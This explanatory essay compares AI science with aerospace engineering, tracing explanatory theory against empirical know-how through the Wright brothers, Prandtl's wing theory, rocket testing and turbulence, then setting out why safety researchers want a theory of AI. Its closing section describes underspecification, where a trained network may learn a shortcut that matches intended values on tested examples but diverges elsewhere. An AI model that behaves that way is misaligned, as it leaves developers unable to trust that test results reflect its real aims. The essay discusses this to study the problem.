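# Should AI science be treated like aerospace engineering? Explanatory theory and empirical know-how

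## What is the difference between an explanatory theory and engineering know-how?

Aerospace engineers design aircraft and spacecraft using physical theories, chiefly aerodynamics and structural mechanics, that explain why a wing produces lift and can bear its load. The central product of current artificial intelligence (AI) is the neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that an automatic procedure adjusts during training. People who build neural networks know a great deal about which methods work and much less about why the results behave as they do. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a mathematical theory of training is now emerging, but that theory is unfinished. Some researchers hold that AI needs explanatory theories like those of aeronautics. Others answer that engineers have always built first, tested, and repaired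 what broke.

Alex Flint's essay *Search versus design* distinguishes two ways of making things. In design, people assemble parts whose properties they already know. Someone building a shed needs to know that a length of timber will bear the load and that a saw will cut it to any length, but not how the sawmill produced it. Engineers build aircraft the same way: each subsystem has a simple, accurate description and breaks down into smaller parts with descriptions of their own. Flint notes that when the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft, it considers both flight tests and the manufacturer's account of how each subsystem works. In search, which includes training a neural network, people specify an objective and let an optimisation process try very many candidates until one scores well.

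### How training works

A network turns input numbers into output numbers by multiplying them by its weights, adding up the results and passing them through simple fixed functions, layer after layer. Training repeats a short cycle. It runs the network on an example from the data to get a prediction, and a formula measures how far the prediction is from the right answer. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce that error, and training moves the weight slightly in that direction. In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − η(∂*L*/∂*w*), where *L* is the error and η, the learning rate, scales the step.

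Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, and predicts by multiplying its input by *w*. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and *w* starts at 1, so the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error at that point is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2, or −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, *w* rises by 0.8 to 1.8, the prediction becomes 3.6, and the squared error drops to 5.76. One more step raises *w* to 2.28 and cuts the squared error to about 2.1. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3, where the error is zero.

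Training a large language model means adjusting billions of weights so that it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in stretches of text. Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, traces this approach back to Carl Friedrich Gauss, who in 1801 fitted an equation with six adjustable numbers to 22 sightings of the asteroid Ceres and predicted where it would reappear.

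The objective in this cycle scores only a network's results, not whether a person could follow its parts. Flint argues that since most possible programs are a tangle, a search that ignores comprehensibility will almost always end in one. As a result, researchers typically do not know how their models perform a given task, even though they can read every weight, compute the output for any input, alter any number in mid-calculation and repeat the experiment exactly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes this access and compares it to that of a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe.

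### The table, the account and the builder's eye

Suppose an engineer mounts a wing in a wind tunnel, tilts it one degree at a time and records the lift at each angle in a table. The table shows an *empirical regularity*, a measured pattern that supports prediction within the observed range but doesn't explain why it holds. The engineer can fairly safely use it to estimate the lift between four and five degrees, but not beyond the last angle measured. On many wings, lift rises steadily up to roughly fifteen degrees and then falls because the air stops following the upper surface. An engineer whose table ends at ten degrees couldn't predict this fall from the table alone.

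An *explanatory theory* is an account of why a system has its properties, from which one can derive what would happen if the system or its conditions changed. Roughly, a wing turns the oncoming air downwards, the pressure above it drops below the pressure underneath, and the difference pushes the wing up. With equations for moving air, an engineer can use this account to calculate the lift of a wing that nobody has built yet.

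A builder who has made thirty gliders might look at a drawing and say that this one will drop a wingtip in slow turns. The builder may well be right without being able to say why. This is *know-how*, the practical ability to make something work, which people carry in skills, recipes, test data and rules of thumb. The lift table can also be part of know-how, which includes the ability to use its numbers, whereas "regularity" refers to the pattern in them.

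The debate over how much prediction alone is worth predates the latest AI. *A Reflection on Learning from Data* (2021) recounts an exchange in which the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished models that give insight from models that only predict accurately. The computer scientist Peter Norvig replied that engineering success is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right scientifically.

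### Tests of a good explanation

The philosopher James Woodward proposed that an explanation must answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The main example in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward, 1997) is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. A physicist treats the wire as a row of tiny charges, applies Coulomb's law to each and adds up the contributions. The result is a field of strength λ/(2πε₀*r*), where λ is the charge per unit length, *r* the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant. The same reasoning gives the field for a wire with more charge, a wire bent into a circle, or a charged sphere. It also shows what makes no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron.

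Woodward requires these changes to be *interventions*, meaning changes that can affect the outcome only through the factor under study. A barometer reading falls before a storm, but moving the needle by hand would not cause a storm, so the reading does not explain the storm.

Some relationships hold under a wider range of interventions than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* contrasts Hooke's law with Newton's law of gravitation. Hooke's law, under which a spring pulls back in proportion to its stretch, fails when the spring is stretched too far, while Newton's law holds over a far wider range and fails only where the effects of general relativity become important. On this view explanation comes in degrees. The wind-tunnel table explains a little, because the engineer set the angle and the lift changed as a result, but it doesn't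 show what would happen with a thicker wing.

Neural networks expose a weakness in this test. The philosophers Franklin-Hall and Weslake have objected that it always favours the most detailed description, since more detail lets us answer more questions. Someone with the complete list of a network's weights can answer any number of what-if questions about that network by changing a weight and running it again, yet understand the network no better than before. A real explanation would let them work out the answer without running the network, and would also apply to networks that nobody has trained.

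The physicist David Deutsch sets a stricter standard in his 2009 talk *A new way to explain explanation*. He says a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details and still account for the facts. His example of a bad explanation is the Greek myth in which winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. The myth is testable, and Australia's summer during the Greek winter refutes it. But a believer could easily repair it by adding that Demeter drives the warmth into the other hemisphere. The theory that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons allows no such repair. If both hemispheres had turned out to have summer at the same time, it would have had to be abandoned.

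For Deutsch, forecasting that a trend will continue without a hard-to-vary account of its cause is the same as claiming that "a wizard did it". So he would say that the lift table explains nothing and itself needs explaining, whereas Woodward can credit it with a little explanation. The definition of explanatory theory given above is closer to Deutsch's view because it requires an account of why something happens. Woodward's what-if questions are the way to check whether someone has that account.

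The same strictness is a problem for the idea of engineering with no theory at all. Deutsch (2015) argues in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* that strictly explanationless predictions cannot exist, because any experimenter must be able to explain which variables would spoil the test. How much explanation a test needs is open to question, but it always needs some. Engineers running a wind tunnel test, for example, control the airspeed and ignore the day of the week because they can explain why only the airspeed would affect the result.

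"Hard to vary" is a loose standard, and Deutsch declines to give precise criteria for it. One contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *the worldview of david deutsch*, objects that an explanation with no redundant parts is just a minimal one, so the test would be a version of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. That may be right, which would make Deutsch's idea less original but would hardly change the verdict on Demeter.

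A good explanation should also extend beyond the data that prompted it, a property Deutsch calls reach. Habaraduwa's examples are black holes, which general relativity predicted before anyone had observed one, and the death of the Sun, which astronomers expect although no one has seen it. Habaraduwa contrasts these with trained networks whose performance plummeted after slight changes to medical images or to the layout of a game. The contrast is less clear in Habaraduwa's historical case, where Gauss merely predicts and Johannes Kepler, who found the laws of planetary motion, explains. Gauss's six-number equation came from Kepler's laws, which is largely why 22 sightings were enough. Kepler's laws also show that a theory can explain one thing and still need explaining itself, since his ellipses were an unexplained regularity until Isaac Newton derived them from gravitation.

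### Know-how is knowledge

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946) that know-how is not an inferior substitute for theory. He imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim there is. The opponent memorises them all and still plays badly, because he cannot see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about applying maxims would not help. If every intelligent act had to begin with the intelligent act of consulting a rule, that act would itself have to begin with consulting another rule, and nobody could ever start.

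Philosophers still dispute the conclusion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reports, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson hold that knowing how to swim is knowing a fact, namely that a certain way of moving is a way to swim. The obvious objection is that a beginner could learn this fact by watching a swimmer and still not know how to swim. Defenders answer that the swimmer grasps the fact in a special practical way, a notion critics find obscure or even question-begging. The dispute matters little for engineering, because both sides take know-how to be knowledge and disagree only about whether it is a separate kind.

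Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, showed how much engineering know-how there is. His 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* drew on mid-twentieth-century aircraft design to argue that technology is "an autonomous body of knowledge", distinct from the science it interacts with (quoted in Schmidt 2008). Vincenti sorted what designers know into six categories. The examples on the right are illustrations.

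| Category | What it holds | For an aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts | How the device works, and the usual layout for its kind | Wings for lift, engine for thrust, tail at the back |
| Criteria and specifications | What the device must achieve | The load a wing has to bear |
| Theoretical tools | Mathematics, physical theories, and useful assumptions that engineers may know to be wrong | Equations of airflow |
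| Quantitative data | Measurements, and values to aim for | The lift table |
| Practical considerations | Demands of manufacture, use and maintenance; rules of thumb | Room for a mechanic's hand |
| Design instrumentalities | Procedures, ways of thinking, judgement | Knowing what to calculate first |

Explanatory theory fills part of one row. In *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge*, Stacey, Eckert and colleagues argue that the list should also include methods, the explicit step-by-step procedures that engineers teach one another. For example, engineers use failure modes and effects analysis to evaluate how a design or process could fail, how likely and severe each failure would be, and how it would be detected. Aerospace regulators require some methods.

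Vincenti also listed seven activities that produce engineering knowledge. Transfer from science is only one of them; the others include invention, production and direct trial. de Vries, in *The Nature of Technological Knowledge*, describes this as a very limited contribution from science. That is a fair description of the count, but the count doesn't show how much each activity contributes. The list also includes theoretical research by engineers, so a small contribution from science need not mean a small contribution from theory.

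De Vries's own case study, from chip-making, shows how the kinds of knowledge mix. In 1967 Else Kooi, a chemist at the Philips research laboratory, heated a silicon wafer coated with silicon nitride, hoping that oxide would grow under the coat. It grew only on the uncoated back. Kooi saw at once that a partial coat would let him grow oxide exactly where he wanted it, and then spent years working on the problems that followed. He stripped the nitride without harming the oxide by using a lead compound he remembered from an earlier experiment. Kooi needed both the fixes that rested on a diagnosis of the cause and those that came from memory and persistence.

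### Building, predicting and assuring

People arguing over whether AI needs theory often conflate three claims: that explanatory theory is needed to build capable systems, that it is needed to predict how those systems will behave, and that it is needed for safety assurance. Safety assurance means giving justified confidence, before and during use, that a system will not cause unacceptable harm.

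Evidence for or against one of these claims may have no bearing on the others. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) notes that James Watt improved the steam engine before there was a mature thermodynamics. This counts heavily against the claim about building, but it does not show that Watt could have predicted which boilers would burst. The expert synthesis *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes how and why general-purpose models acquire new capabilities as "often difficult to predict, even for developers", in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*.

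An example in Flint's essay shows the difference between building a system, predicting its behavior, and trusting it when an error would be disastrous. Someone who knows nothing about sorting algorithms trains a network to sort lists of whole numbers. Conditions are nearly ideal, because the right answer is always known and the supply of examples is unlimited. The network passes every test. Building it therefore took no theory of how it sorts, and the test results are a decent basis for predicting that it will sort new lists, provided they resemble the ones tested. But suppose a single wrong output would kill many people. However long the testing went on, it covered lists only up to some length and numbers only up to some size, and the results don't show what the network does beyond those limits. Flint would refuse to rely on the network before taking it apart, writing down what each piece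 does, and checking whether the pieces together form a correct sorting procedure. A person can agree with Flint about this and still think that theory was useless for building the network.

Flint does not consider that a short conventional program could avoid this difficulty by checking that each output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input, and running an ordinary sorting routine whenever the check failed. Users could then rely on the system without anyone understanding the network, as long as the checker was understood. This works because "sorted" has an exact definition that a program can test. Nobody has a comparable definition of a safe answer for a network that gives medical advice or writes software on request.

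## Did aircraft come before the theory of flight?

Aircraft mostly came before the theory of flight. Orville Wright flew a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903, and British experts were still arguing in the 1920s about why wings lift. But the Wright brothers did have some theory. They had an equation for lift, though one number in it was badly wrong, and a table of measurements that they at first misapplied. They also had a sound idea of their own about steering.

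### What the Wrights inherited

The basic layout of the aeroplane was about a century old. Early experimenters had tried to copy birds, whose flapping wings provide both lift and thrust. The English inventor George Cayley separated the two and launched a fixed-wing glider by hand from a hilltop. Anderson, in *The Grand Designers*, calls this the first flight of an aeroplane in its modern form. In the 1890s the German engineer Otto Lilienthal made about two thousand glides and published a table of the lift of a curved wing at different angles. He died after a crash in 1896.

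Engineers who studied flight before the Wrights usually concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a light enough motor. Octave Chanute, an American engineer who built gliders and advised the brothers, recalled this when he introduced Wilbur Wright's 1901 address *Some Aeronautical Experiments*. But Wilbur thought that wings and engines were already nearly good enough and that the main difficulty was balancing and steering.

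To work out how big a wing they needed, the brothers used a formula that appears in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story*:

*L* = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*

*L* is the lift in pounds, *S* the wing area in square feet and *V* the airspeed in miles per hour. *C* is a coefficient for the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, which they took from Lilienthal's table. The factor *k* is the push, in pounds, of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a square foot of flat plate facing it. The accepted value was 0.005. People called it Smeaton's coefficient, after an engineer who published experiments on windmills and waterwheels in 1759. But others derived the number from his paper, according to the Commission's *Smeaton's Coefficient*.

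The Wright brothers' 1901 glider should have lifted 250 pounds, including the pilot, in a 15-mile-an-hour wind at an angle of five degrees. NASA records that it could barely lift its own 100 pounds, and at a much steeper angle. The brothers concluded that *k*, the pressure coefficient in the lift equation, was nearer 0.0033 than the accepted 0.005. The modern value is 0.00326. For a wing of 290 square feet with a lift coefficient of 0.5, in a 20-mile-an-hour wind, the equation gives 290 pounds of lift with the old value of *k* and 191 with the brothers' value.

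The error in the coefficient explains only part of the shortfall, though popular accounts often stop there. Replacing 0.005 with 0.0033 cuts the predicted lift by a third, but by NASA's account the glider fell short by two thirds. Something else must have removed about half of the remaining lift. Lilienthal's table was empirically sound, but it came from one particular curved wing, about six and a half times as long as it was wide. The Wrights applied it outside its range, to a flatter wing only about three times as long as it was wide.

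### The wind tunnel

The Wright brothers first checked Lilienthal's table with a bicycle. They mounted a free-turning wheel on it, fixed a small curved wing and a flat plate to the wheel's rim, and pedalled. The forces on the wing and plate should have balanced with the wing at the angle given in the table, but the wheel turned, according to the Centennial of Flight Commission. Either the table or Smeaton's coefficient for air pressure was wrong, and the apparatus was too rough to show which.

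So in the autumn of 1901 the Wrights built a wind tunnel in their bicycle shop, with balances made from hacksaw blades and bits of wire. They quickly tested up to two hundred small wings and carefully measured about fifty at a range of angles. The lift balance compared the lift on a model wing with the push of the same wind on small flat plates. Both forces grew with the square of the airspeed, so the speed and Smeaton's coefficient cancelled out, leaving only *C*. By mid-December, according to *Kitty Hawk in a Box*, they had found that Lilienthal's table was largely correct after all.

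They also found that long, narrow wings did better than short, broad ones. Their 1901 glider had wings 22 feet long and 7 feet wide. The 1902 glider, with wings 32 feet long and 5 feet wide, lifted about as much as they had calculated. The Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company, an online museum, credits them as the first to check laboratory results against an aircraft in flight. This may matter more than the tunnel, since others had built tunnels before.

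### Steering

The Wrights made bicycles, which fall over unless the rider keeps correcting, and they expected a pilot to do the same. Many of their contemporaries wanted a machine that would keep itself level. In 1899 Wilbur was idly twisting a cardboard box when he saw that a pair of wings could twist the same way, so that one side would meet the air at a steeper angle, lift more and rise. The brothers tried this "wing warping" on a kite with a five-foot span before building a glider.

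The Wright brothers' control system didn't fully work until 1902. Their new glider had a fixed upright tail, and sometimes, when the pilot tried to level the wings, the glider slid towards the low side and spun into the sand. The brothers worked out that the wing with more lift also has more drag, which holds it back and swings the nose the wrong way, and that the fixed tail made the swing worse once the glider was slipping sideways. Orville suggested a movable tail, and Wilbur proposed linking it to the wing-warping controls. They made between 700 and 1,000 glides that autumn.

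The knowledge behind the Wrights' 1903 machine can be roughly divided into theory, measurement and trial. The form of the lift equation and the reasoning about the tail came from theory. So did the treatment of the propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral, which let the Wrights design one from their wind-tunnel data. They measured the coefficients, and learned by trial how to handle the machine and that a fixed tail was dangerous. They could not explain why a curved surface lifts.

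The resulting aircraft could barely fly. Fred Culick, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology who helped build a replica, told the *Los Angeles Times* that he doubted the original could have reached flying speed without that day's 27-mile-an-hour headwind.

### Why a wing lifts

Part of the missing explanation was already in print. In 1902 Wilhelm Kutta, a mathematician in Munich whose interest came from Lilienthal's gliders, published a calculation of the lift on a curved plate. Nikolai Joukowski in Moscow gave the general result in 1906. For each metre of a very long wing,

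*L*′ = ρ*V*Γ

where ρ is the density of the air, *V* the speed of flight and Γ the *circulation*. To find the circulation, go once round the wing on a closed path and add up, step by step, the speed of the air along the path multiplied by the length of the step. If the air moves faster over the top than underneath, the sum is not zero, and the wing has lift in proportion.

The theorem does not determine the size of the circulation, Γ. To find it, Kutta and Joukowski assumed that air leaves a sharp rear edge smoothly instead of whipping round it, which only one value of Γ allows. For a thin flat plate of width *c* at angle α, that value is Γ = π*cV* sin α. Substituting it into the theorem and dividing by ½ρ*V*²*c* gives the lift coefficient as now defined, 2π sin α, which rises by roughly 0.11 for each degree of tilt. An engineer could have read a similar slope from a wind-tunnel table, slightly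 lower for a real wing. The theory explains the slope and also gives it for shapes that nobody has tested in a tunnel.

The calculation treats air as frictionless, and in frictionless air a long wing would have no drag. Ludwig Prandtl, a German engineer, resolved this in a short paper to a congress of mathematicians in Heidelberg in 1904. He said that air touching a surface sticks to it, so the air's speed climbs from zero at the surface to nearly its full value within a very thin *boundary layer*. Friction has little effect outside this layer, so engineers could use the simple frictionless equations for most of the flow and treat the layer separately, with friction included.

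The same idea explains why lift collapses at steep angles. Air flowing over the rear of the wing moves into rising pressure. If the pressure rises too sharply, the slow air in the boundary layer has too little momentum to keep going. It stops and turns back, and the main flow breaks away from the surface.

### Why long, narrow wings save power

Air spills round the tips of a real wing, from the high pressure below to the low pressure above, and leaves a pair of whirling wakes behind the aircraft. The air between them sinks. Prandtl's *lifting-line theory*, published in 1918 and 1919, calculates this sinking flow by replacing the wing with a line of circulation that varies from tip to tip. Because the wing is flying in air that is moving slightly downwards, its lift tilts slightly backwards. The backward part is *induced drag*, which a wing of limited length produces whenever it generates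 lift.

In Prandtl's theory, the best case is lift that tapers off towards the tips in the shape of half an ellipse. The answer is then the same as if the wing pushed down evenly on all the air passing through a circle as wide as its span, which makes an example easy to work out.

A hypothetical aircraft has a mass of 1,000 kilograms, and so a weight of 9,810 newtons. It flies at 50 metres per second near sea level, where air has a density of 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre. Its wings have an area of 16 square metres. In the first case, they are 8 metres from tip to tip and 2 metres wide.

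- The circle has an area of π × 4², or 50.3 square metres. The air passing through it each second has a mass of 1.225 × 50 × 50.3, or about 3,080 kilograms.
- To hold up 9,810 newtons, the wing must give that air a downward speed of 9,810 ÷ 3,080, or about 3.19 metres per second.
- The energy this takes each second is ½ × 3,080 × 3.19², or about 15.6 kilowatts. Dividing by the speed of flight gives an induced drag of about 313 newtons.

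If the wings are instead 16 metres long and 1 metre wide, their area is the same but the circle is four times as large, so they push down four times as much air at a quarter of the speed. Kinetic energy is proportional to mass and to the square of speed, so the power falls to a quarter, 3.9 kilowatts. The saving is nearly 12 kilowatts, almost a third more than the 12-horsepower (9-kilowatt) engine in the Wrights' 1903 machine could deliver.

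The usual formula for induced drag, *L*²/(½ρ*V*²π*b*²), where *b* is the span, gives the same figures. It also shows that induced drag grows as an aircraft slows down. At 35 metres per second, the shorter wing would have twice the induced drag it had at 50. A designer can compare the drag that a long, thin wing saves with the structural weight it adds, and work out the best compromise on paper.

The Wrights had already learned from their tunnel that narrow wings were better. Prandtl's theory showed how much better, and for any wing. In a 1921 report for the American government's aeronautics committee, he tested the theory on seven wings his laboratory had measured, from a square one to one seven times as long as it was wide. Their curves of lift against drag were all different, but they nearly coincided after he used the theory to convert each one to a single standard wing shape. If the brothers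 had had that conversion in 1901, they could have applied Lilienthal's table to their own stubby wing and predicted much of the shortfall.

### How good mathematics held up the British

British experts, including some of the best mathematical physicists of the time, rejected the circulation theory for more than a decade, as the sociologist of science David Bloor recounts in *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* (2011). The English engineer Frederick Lanchester had reached the central idea independently and published it in 1907. Lanchester sat on the government's Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which Lord Rayleigh chaired from 1909, but the committee's mathematicians did not take up the theory.

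Their objection was a good one. Lord Kelvin had proved that circulation around a wing can never begin in a frictionless fluid that starts at rest, and every aircraft starts at rest. So the theory used a frictionless fluid to calculate the effects of a circulation that only friction could have created. This looked like a trick to people trained at Cambridge to derive results from true equations.

The British had an alternative to circulation theory. In 1876, Rayleigh had calculated the lift on a tilted plate when the flow breaks away at both edges and leaves a pocket of dead air behind it. The result is far too low. At five degrees, the lift coefficient is about 0.13, while circulation theory gives 0.55, which is close to what thin plates really produce. When Rayleigh's theory failed, the British hoped for a solution of the full equations for fluids with friction, which nobody could solve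 for a wing. Prandtl and his colleagues at Göttingen knew that real air has friction, but they treated the frictionless fluid as a tool and kept it because it gave the right forces.

British opinion turned in favor of the theory in the 1920s. Hermann Glauert, who worked at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough and had visited Prandtl, argued for it and wrote the standard English textbook on it. Experimenters at the National Physical Laboratory measured the air around a model wing and found roughly the amount of circulation that the theorem required. Friction at the rear edge starts the circulation by shedding a whirl of air as the wing begins to move.

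Bloor explains the two responses by two traditions, Cambridge mathematical physics and German technical mechanics, each with its own standards for a good theory. He would resist calling the British response a simple mistake. That seems fair to the people involved, but only the German tradition produced a method for designing wings in those years. The British failure did little harm to the country's aircraft. Firms such as Sopwith built excellent fighters during the First World War, using wind-tunnel data and experience, while Britain's leading theorists had no workable theory of lift.

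### Testing that carried on beside the theory

Propellers were a harder problem than wings. The available theory treated each slice of a blade as a small wing and largely ignored the air the propeller itself set in motion. A chapter of Vincenti's 1990 book describes how William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University worked around this limitation between 1916 and 1926.

They varied one feature at a time and measured what happened. They began with 48 wooden model propellers, each three feet across, which covered combinations of five features, including the width of the blades and their pitch (how far the propeller would screw forward in one turn). In a wind tunnel built for the purpose, they measured the thrust and the turning force on each model at many speeds. They eventually tested more than a hundred models. Designers could use the resulting charts to choose a propeller for a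 particular engine and aircraft, and to see how much a change of shape would reduce efficiency, without needing to know why the curves had the shapes they did.

Even so, the charts would have been useless for real aircraft without a little theory. Durand and Lesley relied on a scaling rule. Two propellers of the same shape behave nearly alike if they have the same value of *V*/*nD*, where *V* is the forward speed, *n* the number of turns per second and *D* the diameter. A propeller 2.5 metres across, turning 20 times a second and flying at 40 metres per second, has a value of 0.8, as does a 0.9-metre model turning 25 times a second in an 18-metre-per-second wind. The rule comes from an argument about which quantities can matter, and it doesn't describe how air flows round a blade. When they later compared their models with full-size propellers in flight, the results differed by several per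 cent, partly because the rule leaves out effects of size and compressibility.

Four decades later, American engineers had a mature theory of fluids and the first large computers, but they met a problem in the F-1 rocket engine that theory could describe but not solve. Five F-1s powered the first stage of the Saturn V moon rocket, each producing about 1.5 million pounds of thrust. In some tests, the burning in the chamber synchronized with pressure waves bouncing across it. Each wave made the fuel burn faster in one place, which strengthened the next wave, and this could destroy the engine within a fraction of a second. An engine was destroyed this way on a test stand in June 1962.

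NASA and the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, set up a team to fix the instability. Theorists could calculate the patterns of pressure waves in the chamber, which suggested fitting partitions, called baffles, across the plate that sprayed in the fuel and liquid oxygen. But they could not calculate which arrangement of baffles and spray holes would make the burning stable. An engine might also run well many times before it failed, so the team set off small bombs inside running engines and timed how long the disturbance took to die away. In their 1993 review of the programme, Joseph Oefelein and Vigor Yang count about 2,000 full-scale tests. In the final design, disturbances died away within about a tenth of a second, and none of the 65 F-1 engines that flew failed.

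This is probably the best case in aerospace for building, testing and repairing. It was also very expensive, and it worked only because the engineers could provoke the dangerous failure whenever they liked and a failure on the test stand destroyed only an engine.

### What nobody has explained about turbulence

Most of the flow in a rocket chamber, and much of it over an airliner, is turbulent. In turbulence, as Plus Maths' *Maths in a minute* puts it, measurements of speed and direction at points very close together can be very different. The trouble is not that physicists lack the equations. For a fluid such as slow-moving air, whose density hardly changes, the Navier–Stokes equations are

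ρ(∂**u**/∂*t* + **u**·∇**u**) = −∇*p* + μ∇²**u** + **f**,  with ∇·**u** = 0

Here **u** is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, μ the stickiness of the fluid and **f** any outside force such as gravity. The left side is mass times acceleration for a small parcel of fluid, and the right side is the sum of the forces on it. The second equation means that no fluid appears or vanishes.

Solving them directly for a whole airliner would mean following every eddy down to a fraction of a millimetre, which is far beyond ordinary design work. Engineers solve for averages instead, but averaging creates a new unknown because the term **u**·∇**u** involves products of speeds. Suppose the speed at some point alternates equally between 8 and 12. The average speed is 10, and 10² is 100, but the average of 8² and 12² is 104. The difference of 4 depends on the size of the fluctuations, which can't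 be calculated from the average speed. An equation for the fluctuations contains further unknown averages, and adding more equations always adds more unknowns. Engineers therefore use a *turbulence model*, a plausible formula containing constants that they adjust to fit experiments. Such models work well on flows like those used to fit them but are much less reliable where the flow is about to break away from a wing. Nobody has derived a general replacement for these models from the equations, or a general way to predict where smooth flow will turn turbulent.

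Mathematicians also did not know until September 2026 whether smooth flows that obey these equations always stay smooth, or whether the speed at some point can become infinite in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, in which one of its internal models proved that such a "blow-up" can happen. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes 10,000 AI agents working on the problem and a proof checked in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. Three days after OpenAI's publication, the institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled".

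That proof used the outside force **f**. The official wording allows one, but Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the force was so contrived that many specialists felt the real question was still open. Three other mathematicians soon proved that the method cannot work without a force of this kind. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved blow-up with no outside force, again with a Lean formalization. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof starts from a computed flow that nearly repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies close by.

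For aircraft this changes almost nothing. Real air cannot move infinitely fast, so a blow-up marks where the equations stop describing air. Florian Schaefer of New York University says in Kovac's *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* that the equations were always an approximation, and that engineers use them where the approximation is good. In the same article Justin Beroz, who runs a company specialising in turbulence, estimates that about half the time and cost of developing a new airliner goes on physical models and wind tunnels, because the software is not good enough. Beroz has a commercial interest in saying so, and his estimate may be too high. But designers still test, more than a century after Prandtl's paper, and they had used these equations all that time without knowing whether the solutions always made sense.

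### What do the Wrights show?

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, offers the Wrights as a model for developing a dangerous technology. They put control before power, flew their gliders as kites, stayed low and practised over soft sand. Crawford also describes their approach as trial and error, arguing that existing theory could not have guided them and was partly wrong.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, accepts these facts but disagrees with how they are described. He argues that testing an aeroplane nobody can steer could easily kill the pilot, so the Wright brothers had to learn most of what they needed from kites, birds, and model wings in a wind tunnel. On this reading, the question for AI is what could serve the same purpose as the wind tunnel.

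Wentworth is right that "trial and error" undersells the Wright brothers' work. Their wind tunnel programme was planned measurement, and it spared them a great many crashes. But the tunnel measured lift and drag and had little to do with control. The brothers tested wing warping on a kite, then found its worst flaw, and the cure, in piloted flights. The 1902 glider was very nearly the aeroplane without its engine. On control, Crawford is closer to the truth. The trials were survivable because the brothers could fly low and slowly while they were still making errors.

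A sharper dispute followed Nate Soares's *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that AI was a science when researchers were trying and failing to build a theory of thinking, but had since become a matter of training enormous networks without understanding them. One commenter replied that this was like saying aerodynamics stopped being a science once people built planes. Another said it was revisionist to describe the Wrights as control researchers. This commenter argued that the Wrights had ground away at making gliders perform better, and that they could solve control only once they had a good enough glider to work with.

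The dates support each side in part. The Wrights devised wing warping in 1899, before they had any trouble with lift, so they were working on control early. But they found the serious flaw in their fixed tail only after wind tunnel data had helped them build an efficient glider. If they had refused to improve the wings until they had mastered steering, they would have been learning to steer a machine that could hardly fly. This counts against any plan to finish all the work on control before starting on capability. It counts much less against Soares, who expects the two to be intertwined. He regards that as part of the danger, because the understanding needed to direct an AI system would also help people make it more powerful.

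A defender of Soares in the same discussion denied that people who train language models are in the Wrights' position, and compared them to ancient cooks and healers with a few shallow rules of thumb. The comparison understates the measurements AI researchers have, but it has some truth. By 1903 the Wrights could calculate in advance the lift of their wings, the drag on the aircraft and the thrust of their propellers, and then check from those figures whether the aircraft would fly. They lacked the theory of circulation, but they had a separate, tested number for each part and a reason to think the numbers could be combined.

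## Why do some researchers say AI needs an explanatory theory?

Most researchers who want a theory of AI want it for safety. They accept that companies can build powerful systems without one. Their worry is about relying on those systems in conditions that nobody could try out first. The strongest version of their argument has four premises:

1. Tests show how a system behaves only in the conditions tested.
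2. Powerful AI systems will meet conditions that nobody can test safely in advance.
3. To extend test results to those conditions, people need to know why the system behaves as it does.
4. Some failures in those conditions would leave no chance to try again.

If all four are true, nobody should rely on such a system without an explanatory theory of it. The argument is about prediction and safety assurance, not about building AI.

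### Passing the same tests in different ways

Suppose a network is meant to return whatever number it receives, and testers try 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules "return *x*" and "return *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)" both pass, because the added part of the second is zero for each of those inputs. Given a 4, the first rule returns 4 and the second returns 28. More tests would expose this formula, but there is always another wrong formula that fits every test so far.

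Neural networks have the same problem, which *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) calls underspecification. Networks with very different weights can score equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. The paper is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Developers mostly attempt this by choosing what to train on, such as examples of helpful answers or people's ratings of answers. A network might learn the intended values or a shortcut that gives the same answers on nearly all the examples.

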